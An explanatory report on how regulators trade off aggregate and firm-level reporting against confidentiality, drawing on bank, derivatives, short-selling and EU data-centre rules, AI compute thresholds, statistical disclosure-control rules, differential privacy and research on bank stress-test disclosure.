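# Aggregate and firm-level reporting to regulators, and the trade-off with confidentiality

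## Aggregate and firm-level reporting, and who sees each

Operators of data centres in the European Union with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment must report each site's energy use, water use and other figures to a European database every year. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), the European Commission and the national government concerned can see the figures for each site, while the public can see only totals for each country and for the Union.

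Regulators in many industries have to choose between aggregate and firm-level reporting. An aggregate figure is a sum or average across several firms in a market, sector or country, without naming them. A firm-level report gives one identified firm's own figures. Firms object less to aggregates because competitors learn little from them, but an aggregate can hide the firm that a regulator most needs to find.

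Reports also differ in who can read them. In regulatory reporting, a firm gives information to an authority, and that information may or may not become public. Public disclosure makes information available to anyone. Flood, Katz and colleagues (2013) say in *Cryptography and the Economics of Supervisory Information* that most discussions in finance assume a regulator must either keep its information secret or publish all of it. They attribute this partly to the worry that a regulator cannot easily guarantee that data shared with a few outsiders will go no further. They also describe intermediate options, such as publishing totals while hiding each firm's details, or sharing information among a few authorities.

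### Four levels of detail

"Aggregate" and "firm-level" are too coarse for most practical questions. Bank regulators have worked out finer distinctions, notably in the Financial Stability Board's *Understanding Financial Linkages* (2011), a proposal for a common reporting form for the world's largest banks. (The Board coordinates financial regulators across the major economies.) With its banking terms widened to fit other industries, the levels run as follows:

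1. A market or national total, such as the sum of all US banks' claims on borrowers in Brazil.
2. One firm's total, such as a single bank's total assets. US banks give this figure in a quarterly filing known as a call report.
3. One firm's position towards a whole sector or country, such as the amount that one bank has lent in Brazil, or to hedge funds. The Board's term is "institution-to-aggregate" data. The bank has a name here; only the other side of the relationship is lumped together.
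4. One firm's position towards a named counterparty, site or model. A counterparty is the other side of a contract, so in banking this might be what one bank would lose if another named bank failed ("institution-to-institution" data). In AI it might be the power that a company draws at one address, or the computation that it spent on one model.

A firm's exposure is what it could lose through a particular borrower, market or event. Exposure-level data are firm-level data broken down by counterparty, country, contract, site or model, in enough detail to locate a particular risk.

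A single reporting scheme can provide different levels of detail to different audiences. US banks with $30 million or more in claims on foreign residents file a quarterly form that breaks those claims down by country. Under the Federal Reserve's *FFIEC 009/FFIEC 009a*, the individual filings are confidential, but the Federal Reserve publishes the totals and gives them to staff at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel that serves central banks. A bank whose exposure to one country exceeds 1 percent of its total assets or 20 percent of its capital must also file a supplement. The FFIEC, the joint council of US bank regulators that issues the form, makes individual banks' supplements public, though a bank may request confidential treatment if it believes disclosure would substantially harm its competitive position.

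Authorities also report to one another. The BIS runs a confidential data hub on large global banks and sends reports from it to those banks' home supervisors. The hub has held data on the banks' exposures to named counterparties since March 2013 (Financial Stability Board, 2013).

Public reports of individual positions are less common, but the European Union requires them for some short selling. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. The requirement covers every short position above 0.5 percent of a company's shares, according to Global Trading's *FCA plans to anonymise short selling, speed up processing*.

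The table sets the four levels against three audiences, with one example for each pairing.

| Level of detail | The firm's own regulator | Other authorities | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market or national total | US banks' combined claims on each country, which US regulators add up from the banks' filings | The same sums, passed to the BIS | Data-centre totals for each EU country |
| One firm's total | A US bank's total assets, in its call report | A large bank's balance-sheet data, in the BIS hub | The same call report, which anyone can read |
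| One firm towards a sector or country | A US bank's claims on each foreign country | A large bank's exposures to national markets and sectors, in the BIS hub | A US bank's unusually large country exposures, in the supplement |
| One firm towards a named counterparty, site or model | The energy use of one European data centre | A large bank's exposure to another named bank, in the BIS hub | A large short position in one company, in the EU |

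The right-hand column is less settled than the table suggests. The directive behind the European data-centre rule also requires operators to publish some site figures themselves, subject to trade secrecy. The EUDCA, the data-centre operators' trade association, considers this hard to reconcile with the confidentiality clause and concludes that each member state has to choose which approach to follow, so the same kinds of figures could be public in one country and confidential in another.

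The top-left entry also needs a caveat. US regulators know the combined claims of US banks because they hold every bank's filing and add them up. A regulator that receives only the total is much harder to find.

### Two arrangements under one name

People use "aggregate reporting" for two arrangements that differ in what the regulator sees. Under published totals, the regulator collects each firm's figures, keeps them confidential and releases only sums. Under totals-only collection, the regulator receives only a sum and never sees individual firms' figures.

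Readers can easily mistake aggregate publication for aggregate reporting to the regulator, as Britain's change to its short-selling rules shows. On 13 July 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial markets, stopped disclosing individual short positions and began publishing one combined, anonymised figure for each company. Firms must still report their positions to the FCA above a threshold of 0.2 percent, and the FCA builds its daily totals from those reports. The regulator therefore still sees the names behind the reported positions, although the public no longer does.

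In most of the precedents, the regulator collects each firm's numbers and publishes only totals. The European data-centre database and the American figures on foreign lending both work this way. These precedents are good evidence that an industry can operate, and the public can learn something, without each firm's numbers being published. But since the regulators had those numbers in every case, the precedents are not evidence that a regulator could manage without them.

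Some bodies collect only totals, mostly indirectly rather than from the firms themselves. The BIS sometimes prepares special reports from its hub for selected international financial institutions, but only in aggregate form and only after all the banks' home supervisors have approved. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declare national totals for certain chemicals to the treaty's inspectorate, alongside separate declarations for individual plants. In both cases, an authority closer to the firms holds the detailed data and can consult it.

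The European data-centre rule offers a closer match. In a colocation data centre, several customers install and run their own servers in one building. The operator may collect their figures through an anonymous internal mechanism and report for the building as a whole. The Commission then receives a firm-level report on the operator that combines the customers' figures into a total.

A regulator that collects only totals faces two difficulties that it would avoid by collecting firm-level data and publishing totals. First, a trade association, an auditor, another government or a cryptographic procedure has to compute the totals, and the regulator has to trust the result. Second, errors are harder to find. A regulator that holds the filings can trace an odd total to the firm that misplaced a decimal point or left out a subsidiary, but one that has only the total has to ask every firm.

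### What a regulator wants the data for

Whether an aggregate total is enough depends on the task. Five tasks recur in industry oversight, and their data requirements differ widely.

Totals are best suited to following a trend, such as whether an industry is growing, how fast and in which countries. For this, a regulator needs the same definitions every year and the participation of the important firms, but it has little need for firms' names. Among the sample questions in its 2011 proposal, the Financial Stability Board asked whether large banks were collectively building up commercial property loans in particular countries, which could be answered with a well-made total. The Board then asked which banks were heavily exposed and through which instruments, which could not.

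Whether a regulator needs firm-level reports to enforce a limit depends on what the limit applies to. If the law caps a whole country's output or emissions, comparing the national total with the cap shows whether the country has complied. If the law limits each firm, the total may not reveal a violation. Suppose that ten firms are each allowed to hold at most 10 units of something and that their total is 80. Every firm could hold 8 units, within the limit, or one could hold 35 and the other nine 5 each.

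To find the firm that breaks the limit, a regulator needs data that identify the firm, and usually the site or contract as well, so that an inspector knows where to go. Totals are still useful in two-step monitoring, where a regulator uses them to notice a problem and then examines firm-level data to find its source. The second step works only if the detailed records exist, the regulator has the legal power to demand them, and the total was sensitive enough for the problem to show up in it, which was not the case in the example above.

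Regulators also need data quickly in an emergency. During the financial crisis of 2008, authorities had statistics on the links between national banking systems, but the Financial Stability Board judged these too coarse and too slow to show how one bank's failure would spread to others. The Board acknowledged that nobody can know whether better data would have changed what governments did. It proposed that, alongside regular reports, banks should be able to produce predefined data quickly on request. The FCA can similarly require additional information from market participants in exceptional circumstances. An authority can therefore manage with fairly limited data in ordinary times, provided that firms keep more detailed data ready.

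Firm-level data that only the regulator can see may be enough for the other four jobs, but not for answering to the public. Voters, researchers and people who live near a facility want to check both the industry and whether the regulator is acting. National totals are useful in debates about national policy, but a town cannot learn from them how much water the data centre on its edge consumes. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *Europe’s data centre plans could hike electricity use tenfold, erasing renewable gains*, had no access to official site figures, so they worked with partners to estimate the footprint of about 2,900 active and planned data centres in 32 countries from commercial sources, planning documents and satellite images. Authorities already held reported figures for some of these sites.

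### Compute, clusters and reporting thresholds

Lawmakers are still deciding what AI companies must report and to whom. A few US states already ask for firm-level information. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. No comparable federal bill had become law by December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) counted three serious bills before Congress, each of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

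Much of the discussion concerns compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, distinguishes two meanings of the word. It can mean the hardware, chiefly specialised chips, on which developers build and run AI systems, or the amount of calculation that a task uses. Training compute is the amount of calculation used in training, when the developer feeds a model data and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well.

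The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one basic arithmetic step on numbers in a format computers use for very large and very small values. FLOP counts operations, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip performs them. The two are like a car's distance travelled and its speed.

The quantities are very large, so people write them as powers of ten. A single chip running steadily at 10^15 FLOP/s would take about 3,200 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand such chips, if they shared the work perfectly, would take about 116 days. Developers therefore train large models on clusters, which are groups of chips connected closely enough to work on one job.

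A site, a cluster and a model are thus different things, reported in different units. The European data-centre rule measures a site's equipment in kilowatts of electrical power. A cluster's capacity is a speed, in FLOP/s, and a model's training compute is a quantity, in FLOP. Converting one measure into another requires assumptions about the chips' efficiency, how long they ran and what they were doing, since the same cluster can train a new model or serve millions of users of an old one.

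Regulators usually set a reporting threshold, the size at which a firm, site, model or cluster must start to report. Examples are the 500 kW in the data-centre rule and the $30 million in foreign claims for American banks. For AI models, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government if training compute exceeded 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, sets a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP for the models that face its stricter duties.

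Training compute appeals to lawmakers because developers can estimate it before training, others can verify it afterwards, and more capable models tend to use more of it. But it is a rough guide to danger, and better algorithms can reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Pistillo and colleagues therefore treat a compute threshold as a filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

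Any total built from the reports also excludes whatever falls below the reporting threshold. The FCA's combined short positions leave out every position below 0.2 percent, and a national figure for reported training compute would leave out every run below its threshold. A developer that split its work into ten models, each just under the threshold, would add nothing to the national figure.

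## What a total reveals about the firms behind it

As the earlier example of ten firms showed, a total may not reveal that one firm has exceeded its limit. A smaller example shows how much the total does reveal. Suppose five firms hold 100 units in total and the law allows each firm at most 50. They might hold 20 each, or Firm A might hold 60, which is over the limit, and the other four 10 each.

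The total does set some bounds. When n firms hold a total of T, and no firm can hold less than zero, the largest firm must have at least the average and cannot have more than everything:

T/n ≤ largest holding ≤ T

In the example, the largest firm holds between 20 and 100. The total can also sometimes show whether any firm has exceeded the limit. All five firms must comply if the total is 50 or less, and at least one must be over the limit if the total is above 250, which is five times the limit. A total between those figures doesn't settle the question. This uncertain range grows with the number of firms, and for a hundred firms under the same limit it runs from 50 to 5,000.

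### Measures of concentration

A regulator learns more if it also receives a measure of how unevenly the firms share the total. Economists often use the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' shares. It ranges from 1/n, when all firms are equal, to 1, when one firm holds everything. For the two cases above:

- 20, 20, 20, 20, 20: 5 × 0.2² = 0.20
- 60, 10, 10, 10, 10: 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40

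With five firms, an index of 0.20 means that all are equal, so none is above 50. Any index below 0.3125 would prove that all five comply, because if one firm holds half, the index is lowest when the other four split the rest evenly, and even then it is 0.3125. An index above 0.50 would prove a violation, because the highest possible index within the limit is 0.50, when two firms hold 50 each. An index of 0.40 is between these values, so it doesn't show whether all five comply. Firms holding 48, 40, 10, 1 and 1 would all be within the limit and would also have an index of 0.40 after rounding.

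A count of the firms above the limit shows directly whether any firm has exceeded it. The count is zero when every firm holds 20 and one when Firm A holds 60. The regulator still cannot tell from the count which firm to inspect. Somebody also has to see the individual holdings to calculate an index or a count, unless the regulator trusts each firm to classify itself.

Some regulators publish such measures. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees American markets in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at an agreed price. Alongside its totals for each market, it gives the combined shares of the four largest and eight largest traders. It began doing so in the early 1970s, according to its *Commitments of Traders*.

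A large number of contributors is no evidence that a market is evenly divided, and one extra figure can show how concentrated it is. At the end of 2025, 1,197 American banks reported trading or derivatives activity, according to Reg Report's *Bank trading revenue at $14.9 billion in Q4 2025, OCC says* (2026). (A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as oil or a currency.) From that count alone, the largest bank's share of the market could be as low as 0.08 percent, which is what each bank would have if all shares were equal. But four banks accounted for 85.1 percent of the notional amount, which is the face value used to calculate payments under the contracts. The largest of the four must therefore have at least a quarter of that, or about 21 percent of the market.

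### Offsetting, double counting and delay

Adding up firms' positions can also lose information. In each derivative, one side gains what the other loses. If Firm A would gain 500 from a rise in the oil price and Firm B would lose 500, their net total is zero, just as it would be if neither had traded. *International finance through the lens of BIS statistics* (Avdjiev, McGuire and von Peter, 2025) describes derivatives as in "zero net supply" for this reason.

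Adding up positions without subtracting the opposite ones avoids a total of zero but exaggerates the risk. Firms trade many derivatives "over the counter", directly with each other rather than on an exchange. A firm that wants to get out of such a contract often signs a second one in the opposite direction. Both contracts count towards the notional total, so the total rises even though the firm has reduced its risk. On an exchange, an opposite trade cancels the original position.

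The choice of measure therefore matters a great deal. The BIS's *OTC derivatives statistics at end-June 2025* (2025) puts the notional value of over-the-counter derivatives at $846 trillion and their gross market value, or the cost of replacing the contracts at current prices, at $21.8 trillion. Avdjiev and colleagues point out that even the smaller figure overstates what firms could lose if their counterparties failed, because two firms can often set off what they owe each other. Rankings also depend on the measure. A futures trader with large but balanced positions on both sides may be among the four largest by one of the CFTC's measures but not by the other. A regulator with firm-level data can calculate all of these measures and compare them, but one that receives only a total has to rely on the method its compiler chose.

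Double counting arises when two firms report the same thing. Suppose two dealers have a contract worth 10 with each other, and each also has a contract worth 10 with a customer. The three contracts are worth 30, but the dealers' reports add up to 40. The BIS faces this problem because dealers report their trades with all counterparties, including other reporting dealers. Gruić, Son and von Peter (2025) explain in *Introduction to the BIS derivatives statistics* that the BIS corrects its main totals for the overlap, which it can do because the data show trades with other reporting dealers separately.

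Physical assets can also be counted twice, because the owner of a data centre and a tenant might both report the same servers. A regulator can match the entries and remove the duplicates if the reports include addresses and serial numbers, but if each firm sends only a total, the regulator cannot tell how much the totals overlap.

Delay also makes the totals less informative. The BIS published its figures for the end of June 2025 on 8 December, more than five months later. In July 2026 the latest available figures were still those for the end of 2025, according to ISDA's *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026), a summary by the derivatives industry's trade association. Since the BIS measures positions only twice a year, at the end of June and the end of December, a position that a firm opened in July and closed in November would never appear. The BIS also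 has to estimate some of the figures, because dealers that accounted for a third of gross market value in June 2025 report only every three years.

Totals can be published faster than this. The CFTC publishes Tuesday's positions on Friday. Part of the difference is probably that futures reports go straight to the CFTC, whereas the BIS has to wait for central banks to add up their own dealers' reports.

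### How rivals can use a total

A total can lack the detail a regulator needs and still reveal too much to a competitor that already knows one of the figures in it. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a manual for national statistical offices, gives the example of a region with only two mining companies. If the statistical office publishes their combined turnover, each company can subtract its own figure and learn the other's exactly.

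If a total covers four companies, three would have to pool their figures to work out the fourth's. The handbook describes this as rather theoretical, but a financial adviser who worked for three of them could do the same calculation. A large number of firms doesn't guarantee confidentiality either. If a region has 51 mining companies and one accounts for 99 percent of turnover, the total is almost the same as that company's own figure.

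Disclosure risk is the chance that a reader can work out one firm's figure from a published total. Statisticians worry about it partly because a firm that expects rivals to learn its figures may refuse to answer a survey, or may answer inaccurately if the survey is compulsory.

Statistical offices use several rules to decide when to withhold a total. In the formulas below, x₁ is the largest firm's figure, x₂ the second largest, and so on down to xₙ, and T is their total. An office withholds the total if:

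- there are too few contributors, usually fewer than three: n < 3 (the minimum-contributor rule);
- the m largest firms account for more than k percent of the total: x₁ + … + xₘ > (k/100) × T (the dominance rule);
- the second-largest firm could estimate the largest firm's figure to within p percent: T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁ (the p-percent rule).

The minimum-contributor rule is meant to prevent exact subtraction, while the other two rules are meant to prevent close estimates. Raising the minimum well above three contributors rarely helps, according to Hundepool and colleagues. If 99 of 100 firms already publish their figures, anyone can subtract them from the total to find the last firm's, and no sensible minimum would prevent that.

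The second-largest firm can estimate the largest firm's figure most closely because it has the most to subtract from the total. Its estimate, T − x₂, is too high by the sum of the smaller firms' figures. The p-percent rule requires this error to be at least p percent of the largest firm's figure.

Suppose five firms hold 60, 30, 4, 3 and 3, and the statistical office uses p = 20. The second-largest firm subtracts its own 30 from the total of 100 and estimates the largest firm at 70. The true figure is 60, so the error is 10. The rule requires an error of at least 20 percent of 60, or 12, so the office must withhold the total.

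The table applies the same test to the earlier examples. All four industries have a total of 100.

| Holdings | Herfindahl index | Firms above 50 | Second firm's estimate of the largest | Error | Error required at p = 20 | Can the office publish the total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0.20 | 0 | 80 | 60 | 4 | Yes |
| 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0.40 | 1 | 90 | 30 | 12 | Yes |
| 48, 40, 10, 1, 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 60 | 12 | 9.6 | Yes |
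| 60, 30, 4, 3, 3 | 0.45 | 1 | 70 | 10 | 12 | No |

A very large firm does not by itself make a total unsafe. If five firms hold 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10, the smaller holdings together are large enough to keep any rival from accurately estimating the largest one.

The dominance rule can give a different answer from the p-percent rule. Some offices look only at the largest firm and withhold the total if that firm contributes more than, say, 90 percent of it. The handbook gives an example in which the two largest firms contribute 50,000 and 49,000 to a total of 100,000. The largest firm's share is far below 90 percent, but the second-largest can estimate the largest firm's contribution at 51,000 by subtracting its own contribution from the total, and that estimate is only 2 percent too high. A dominance rule that covers the two largest firms would catch this case, but it also tends to withhold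 some totals that the p-percent rule would allow. Hundepool and colleagues therefore recommend the p-percent rule. *Safety Rules in Statistical Disclosure Control for Tabular Data* (Merola 2018) shows that all of these rules amount to limits on how accurately somebody can estimate part of a total.

### What the rules assume

The p-percent rule assumes that the second-largest firm knows nothing about the smaller ones, but in a close-knit industry it may know a good deal. In the example of firms with 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10 units, if one of the 10-unit firms can guess the combined holdings of the other three to within 25 percent, it can estimate Firm A's holdings to within 7.5 units. That is closer than the 12 units the rule requires. A stricter version of the rule accounts for such knowledge. It treats a total as unsafe when the firms outside the top two hold less than p/q times the largest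 firm's figure, where q is the percentage error in rivals' existing estimates. Here p/q is 20/25, so those three firms would need to hold at least 48 units, but they hold only 30.

An office also has to know which contributors share an owner. Three branches of one company in the same region formally count as three contributors, though a competitor would see them as one. The handbook recommends combining such branches before applying any rule. It also says that offices must keep p and k secret, since a reader who knew them could draw conclusions from whether an office published or withheld a total.

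Firms can agree to take the risk. If the firm with 60 units in the last row of the table consented, the office would only have to protect the other four. The most exposed of these is the firm with 30, which the largest firm can estimate at 40. That error of 10 is well above the required 6 (20 percent of 30), so the office could publish the total. European foreign-trade statistics go further and protect only companies that have asked for protection, because the ordinary rules would remove a very large part of the detailed tables.

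The CFTC uses simple minimums. Its weekly report covers only markets in which at least 20 traders hold positions above its reporting threshold, according to *Commitments of Traders (COT) Reports Descriptions*. A monthly report gives the combined positions of banks in each market that has at least five of them, according to the CFTC's *Explanatory Notes*. That report divides the banks into American and foreign ones. If either group has fewer than four banks, the CFTC gives only the total number of banks in the market, not the number in each group.

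The number of firms and the Herfindahl index would both help a regulator interpret a total, but they also help competitors. If Firm A holds 60 and four small firms hold 10 each, a small firm that sees only the total of 100 knows that Firm A holds at most 90. If it also knows the index and the number of firms, it can calculate that Firm A holds at most 60, which is the true figure. The total was safe to publish by itself, but not with the index. Sending the index only to the regulator would avoid the problem.

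### Several totals at once

Statistical offices usually publish whole tables, and a reader can combine the numbers in them. Hundepool and colleagues give the example of an industry with a total production of €56,600 million, divided into three branches. The figure for one branch is confidential, so the office leaves it blank. The other two branches produce €47,600 million and €8,002 million. Anyone can now fill in the blank:

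56,600 − 47,600 − 8,002 = 998

The office therefore has to withhold a second figure that was not confidential, which is called complementary suppression. If it removes the 8,002 as well, a reader can work out only that the two missing branches add up to 9,000. The office could instead leave out the industry's total, but that is often the number most readers want.

Complementary suppression can still fail. If each of the two missing branches contains only one company, either company can subtract its own figure from 9,000 to find the other's. In larger tables, readers can calculate the highest and lowest possible values of each missing figure from the rows and columns. Statistical offices use software to check that these ranges are wide enough and to choose which additional figures to withhold.

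Publishing a total repeatedly can also reveal an individual firm's figure. Flood and colleagues describe a university that publishes the average salary in each department every month. If one professor joins and nothing else changes, a reader who knows the size of the department can calculate the newcomer's salary. Similarly, if a sixth firm started reporting while the other five firms' figures stayed roughly the same, the rise in the total would be close to the sixth firm's figure.

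More generally, every exact total is an equation with the firms' figures as its unknowns. Five totals, each covering a different group of the same five firms, are normally enough to solve for all five figures. Small errors in the totals do not necessarily prevent this, because good methods exist for solving approximate equations.

Outside information makes the task easier. Flood had earlier identified, with high accuracy, 15 large banks that appeared only as a group in figures from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits. Examiners rate banks on a confidential scale from 1 (best) to 5, and the group consisted of banks with high scores. Flood combined the published totals with the banks' public accounts and the rules for setting their insurance premiums.

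### Adding random noise

Since nobody can predict what outside information a reader might have, computer scientists have looked for protection that does not depend on it. Differential privacy limits how much any one contributor can affect what is published. A procedure A meets the standard if, for any two datasets x and y that differ in only one contributor, and for any set S of possible results,

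Pr(A(x) is in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(A(y) is in S)

Here Pr means probability, and a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. When ε is 1, adding or removing one firm can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. Flood and colleagues give 0.1 and 0.01 as typical values. A reader may still learn something about a firm, but would have learnt nearly as much if the firm had not reported.

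For totals, the usual way to achieve this is the Laplace mechanism. The office first sets Δ, the largest amount by which one firm could change the total. It then adds a random number z from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides:

published figure = T + z, where z has density (1/2b) × e^(−|z|/b) and b = Δ/ε

Removing one firm shifts the centre of this distribution by at most Δ. The probability of any published figure then changes by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), which equals e^ε, as the definition requires.

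The standard deviation of the noise, a measure of its typical size, is √2 × Δ/ε. If each firm can contribute up to 60 units and ε is 1, the standard deviation is about 85. Noise of this size makes a total of 100 almost useless, and the published figure has about a 9 percent chance of being negative. If the total is 50,000 and comes from thousands of firms, the same noise is less than 0.2 percent of it.

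Repeated publication weakens the protection. If an office publishes t figures about the same firms, each with a guarantee of ε, the combined guarantee is only t × ε. To publish twelve monthly totals and keep ε at 1 for the whole year, the office would have to use ε = 1/12 each month, which would raise the standard deviation to about 1,000. Raising ε reduces the noise, but in this case a useful reduction would leave little protection. With ε = 10, the standard deviation would be 8.5, which might be tolerable for a total of 100, but one firm's presence could then change the probability of a result by a factor of about 22,000.

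An office could instead limit each firm's contribution before adding up the total. If it counted at most 20 units per firm, the standard deviation of the noise would fall to 28. But the total for firms with 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10 would then be 60 instead of 100 before any noise was added. *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (2023) finds that in real business statistics, a few very large firms force the same choice between too much noise and too much distortion. The paper also criticises the older method of withholding figures, which has no formal privacy guarantee and can reveal information about large firms with certainty.

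Some researchers have responded by giving firms of different sizes different protection. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025) proposes a method for American employment and wage data that measures the difference between two workplaces by the square roots of their sizes. On that scale, a workplace with 100 employees is as far from one with 121 as a workplace with 10,000 is from one with 10,201. The method can therefore hide a difference of about 20 percent at the smaller workplace but only about 2 percent at the larger one. This makes the totals more accurate but gives proportionally less protection to the largest contributors, which in a concentrated industry are the firms most likely to object.

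### Why concentrated industries are harder

The Laplace formula shows how the problem depends on the structure of an industry. To protect the largest firm fully, Δ must be at least as large as that firm's figure. If its share of the total is s, the standard deviation of the noise, as a proportion of the total, must therefore be at least

√2 × s/ε

With ε = 1, hiding a firm that accounts for 60 percent of the total requires noise of about 85 percent of the total. With five equal firms, the noise is still 28 percent. It falls to 1 percent only if no firm has more than about 0.7 percent of the total, which requires at least 142 firms in the industry.

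Under the rules for withholding totals, an office can never publish a total for only two firms, because nothing is left after subtracting the two largest. With more firms, it can publish only if the combined figures of those outside the top two are large enough to hide the largest firm's figure. So the fewer and more unequal the firms, the harder it is to publish a total that is both informative and confidential. Secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic way of adding up figures without revealing them, does not remove this problem, because a rival can still subtract its own figure from the total.

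A regulator can still receive every firm's figures in confidence. But where a few firms account for most of an industry's activity, as in the training of the largest AI models, a regulator that wants to publish an accurate total may need the largest firms' consent, or may have to accept that those firms will learn something about one another.

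## The arguments for and against disclosing individual firms

Much of the economic research on disclosing individual firms' data concerns banks. American supervisors examine every bank, usually once a year, and give it a CAMELS rating, which covers its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Only the bank's top management sees the rating, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Should Regulators Reveal Information About Banks?* Supervisors also run stress tests, which estimate how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession. They published results for named banks in 2009, and Congress later required publication.

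The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1951 that somebody making a decision alone never does worse, on average, by knowing more. Goldstein and Sapra (2013) explain in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* why this result may not hold for disclosures about banks. The result assumes that the information doesn't change how the bank behaves and that investors don't react to one another. But managers act differently when they know that outsiders will read their figures, and depositors watch what other depositors do.

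### Competitive harm

A common objection to disclosure is that it helps rivals. A firm's figures can reveal its costs, customers or plans, which competitors can use to copy or undercut it. A firm that expects this has less reason to invest in anything new. This is an argument against regulators publishing the figures, but not against firms reporting them to a regulator in confidence, because the harm comes from rivals reading them.

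Goldstein and Sapra doubt that this argument should sway a regulator even in deciding whether to publish. Competitors gain what the disclosing firm loses, so society may lose little or nothing. This reply is good for profits a firm already earns but weaker for innovation. Suppose a firm could spend 10 on a project that would earn 15. If disclosure let rivals take 8 of the 15, the firm would keep only 7 and would not start the project, so nobody would gain.

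Fears of competitive harm can also be exaggerated. Flood and colleagues accept that securities dealers may avoid large positions if everyone can see their orders in advance. But when an electronic trading network called Island stopped displaying its orders in 2002, it lost market share and trading costs rose. In the same year, American regulators began requiring the publication of corporate bond trades within 15 minutes, and bonds became easier to trade. These cases concern orders and trades, which are less sensitive than a firm's plans. American securities law requires listed companies to publish standard accounts but lets them keep trade secrets and strategic plans private.

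### Runs and the chance to share risk

Banks borrow for short periods, largely from depositors, and lend for long ones. Even a sound bank cannot repay all its depositors at once, so anyone who expects the others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw first. If a regulator publishes bad news about a bank, depositors know that the others have seen it too, and the resulting run may close a bank that would otherwise have survived. This is an argument against public disclosure but not against confidential reporting to a supervisor, because depositors don't see confidential reports.

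But secrecy doesn't prevent runs. One bank suffered a run after a false story spread that an employee had stolen a large sum and that accountants were working at night to find out how much. The supposed accountants were workmen repairing the fixtures. In 2008, panic spread partly because investors could not tell solvent banks from insolvent ones.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that disclosing information early can also make insurance impossible. Farmers can insure against hail only while nobody knows whose fields it will hit. If somebody published a reliable list of those fields, no insurer would cover them. The hail would do the same damage, but the farmers it hit would bear the whole loss.

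Banks also insure one another, for example by holding deposits with each other that they can draw on when their own customers withdraw. Goldstein and Sapra describe Goldstein and Leitner's model of such arrangements, in which a bank suffers an extra loss if its assets fall below 1. If one bank will turn out to have 1.3 and another 0.9, and neither knows which it will be, they can agree to share so that each ends up with 1.1. But if the regulator first announces which bank is which, the stronger one will refuse to share, and the weaker one will be left with 0.9 and suffer the extra loss.

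Secrecy stops working when banks are weak on average. If four banks have 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, their average is 0.9, so sharing among all four would leave every bank below 1. If the regulator publishes every figure, the two strongest banks are safe, but nobody will share with the other two. The best policy in the model is to name a group of banks whose average is exactly 1, without saying how strong each one is. Here the group would be the first three, which could then share and avoid the loss, leaving only the fourth bank below 1.

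This solution assumes that banks don't know their own condition. If the bank with 1.2 knew its strength, it would have little reason to share, and the regulator would have to disclose more to get it to take part. Another model leads to similar advice about timing. In *Stress Tests*, from the Smith School of Business, economist Pierre Chaigneau recommends withholding details about individual banks in good times, when the public rightly believes most are healthy, and publishing them when the whole system is in trouble.

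### Evidence from stress tests and emergency loans

The American stress test of 2009 is an example of a regulator naming weak banks during a crisis. It covered the 19 largest bank holding companies, which had about two-thirds of the country's bank assets. Supervisors checked the companies' own estimates of their losses and calculated whether each had enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. On 7 May they announced that ten companies were short by a combined $75 billion, with individual gaps of $0.6 billion to $33.9 billion. Analysts had expected a total of $100 billion to $200 billion.

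Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, studied how investors reacted to the stress test announcements. They used data from before the crisis to estimate how each bank's shares normally moved with an index of financial shares. They then added up the abnormal returns, meaning the price movements this relationship did not explain, over the three days around each announcement. The study covered 18 of the 19 companies because one had no publicly traded shares.

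Shares in the banks with capital gaps rose when the stress test results came out, and the cost of insuring against a default by these banks fell by 0.59 percentage points relative to the other banks. Investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks were short of capital, since the share prices of the two groups had already diverged, but they had not known how large the gaps were. Peristiani and colleagues found that gaps larger than investors expected led to worse returns. *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014), a journal version of the study, reports the same result.

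Naming the weak banks did not cause investors to abandon them. But the government had promised capital to any bank that could not raise it privately, and the chairman of the Federal Reserve had indicated that the government would not use the results to nationalise banks. Without that support, the same announcement might have gone badly. The study also relied on price movements in February to infer investors' expectations, and its sample of 18 banks is small.

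Later studies cover calmer years. Researchers writing for Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, measured the size of each price movement regardless of direction, because good news about one bank can cancel bad news about another in an average. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner found larger movements and more trading than usual around the publication of stress-test results. They found no sign that private research declined. Goldstein and Sapra had suggested that it might, because traders could wait for the official results instead of looking for information themselves, and supervisors would then learn less from market prices.

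Ahnert's *Regulatory stress testing and bank performance* covers 392 observations of share prices around American and European stress tests, 361 for passes and only 31 for fails. On average, the gains after passes outweighed the losses after fails, but some individual losses were large.

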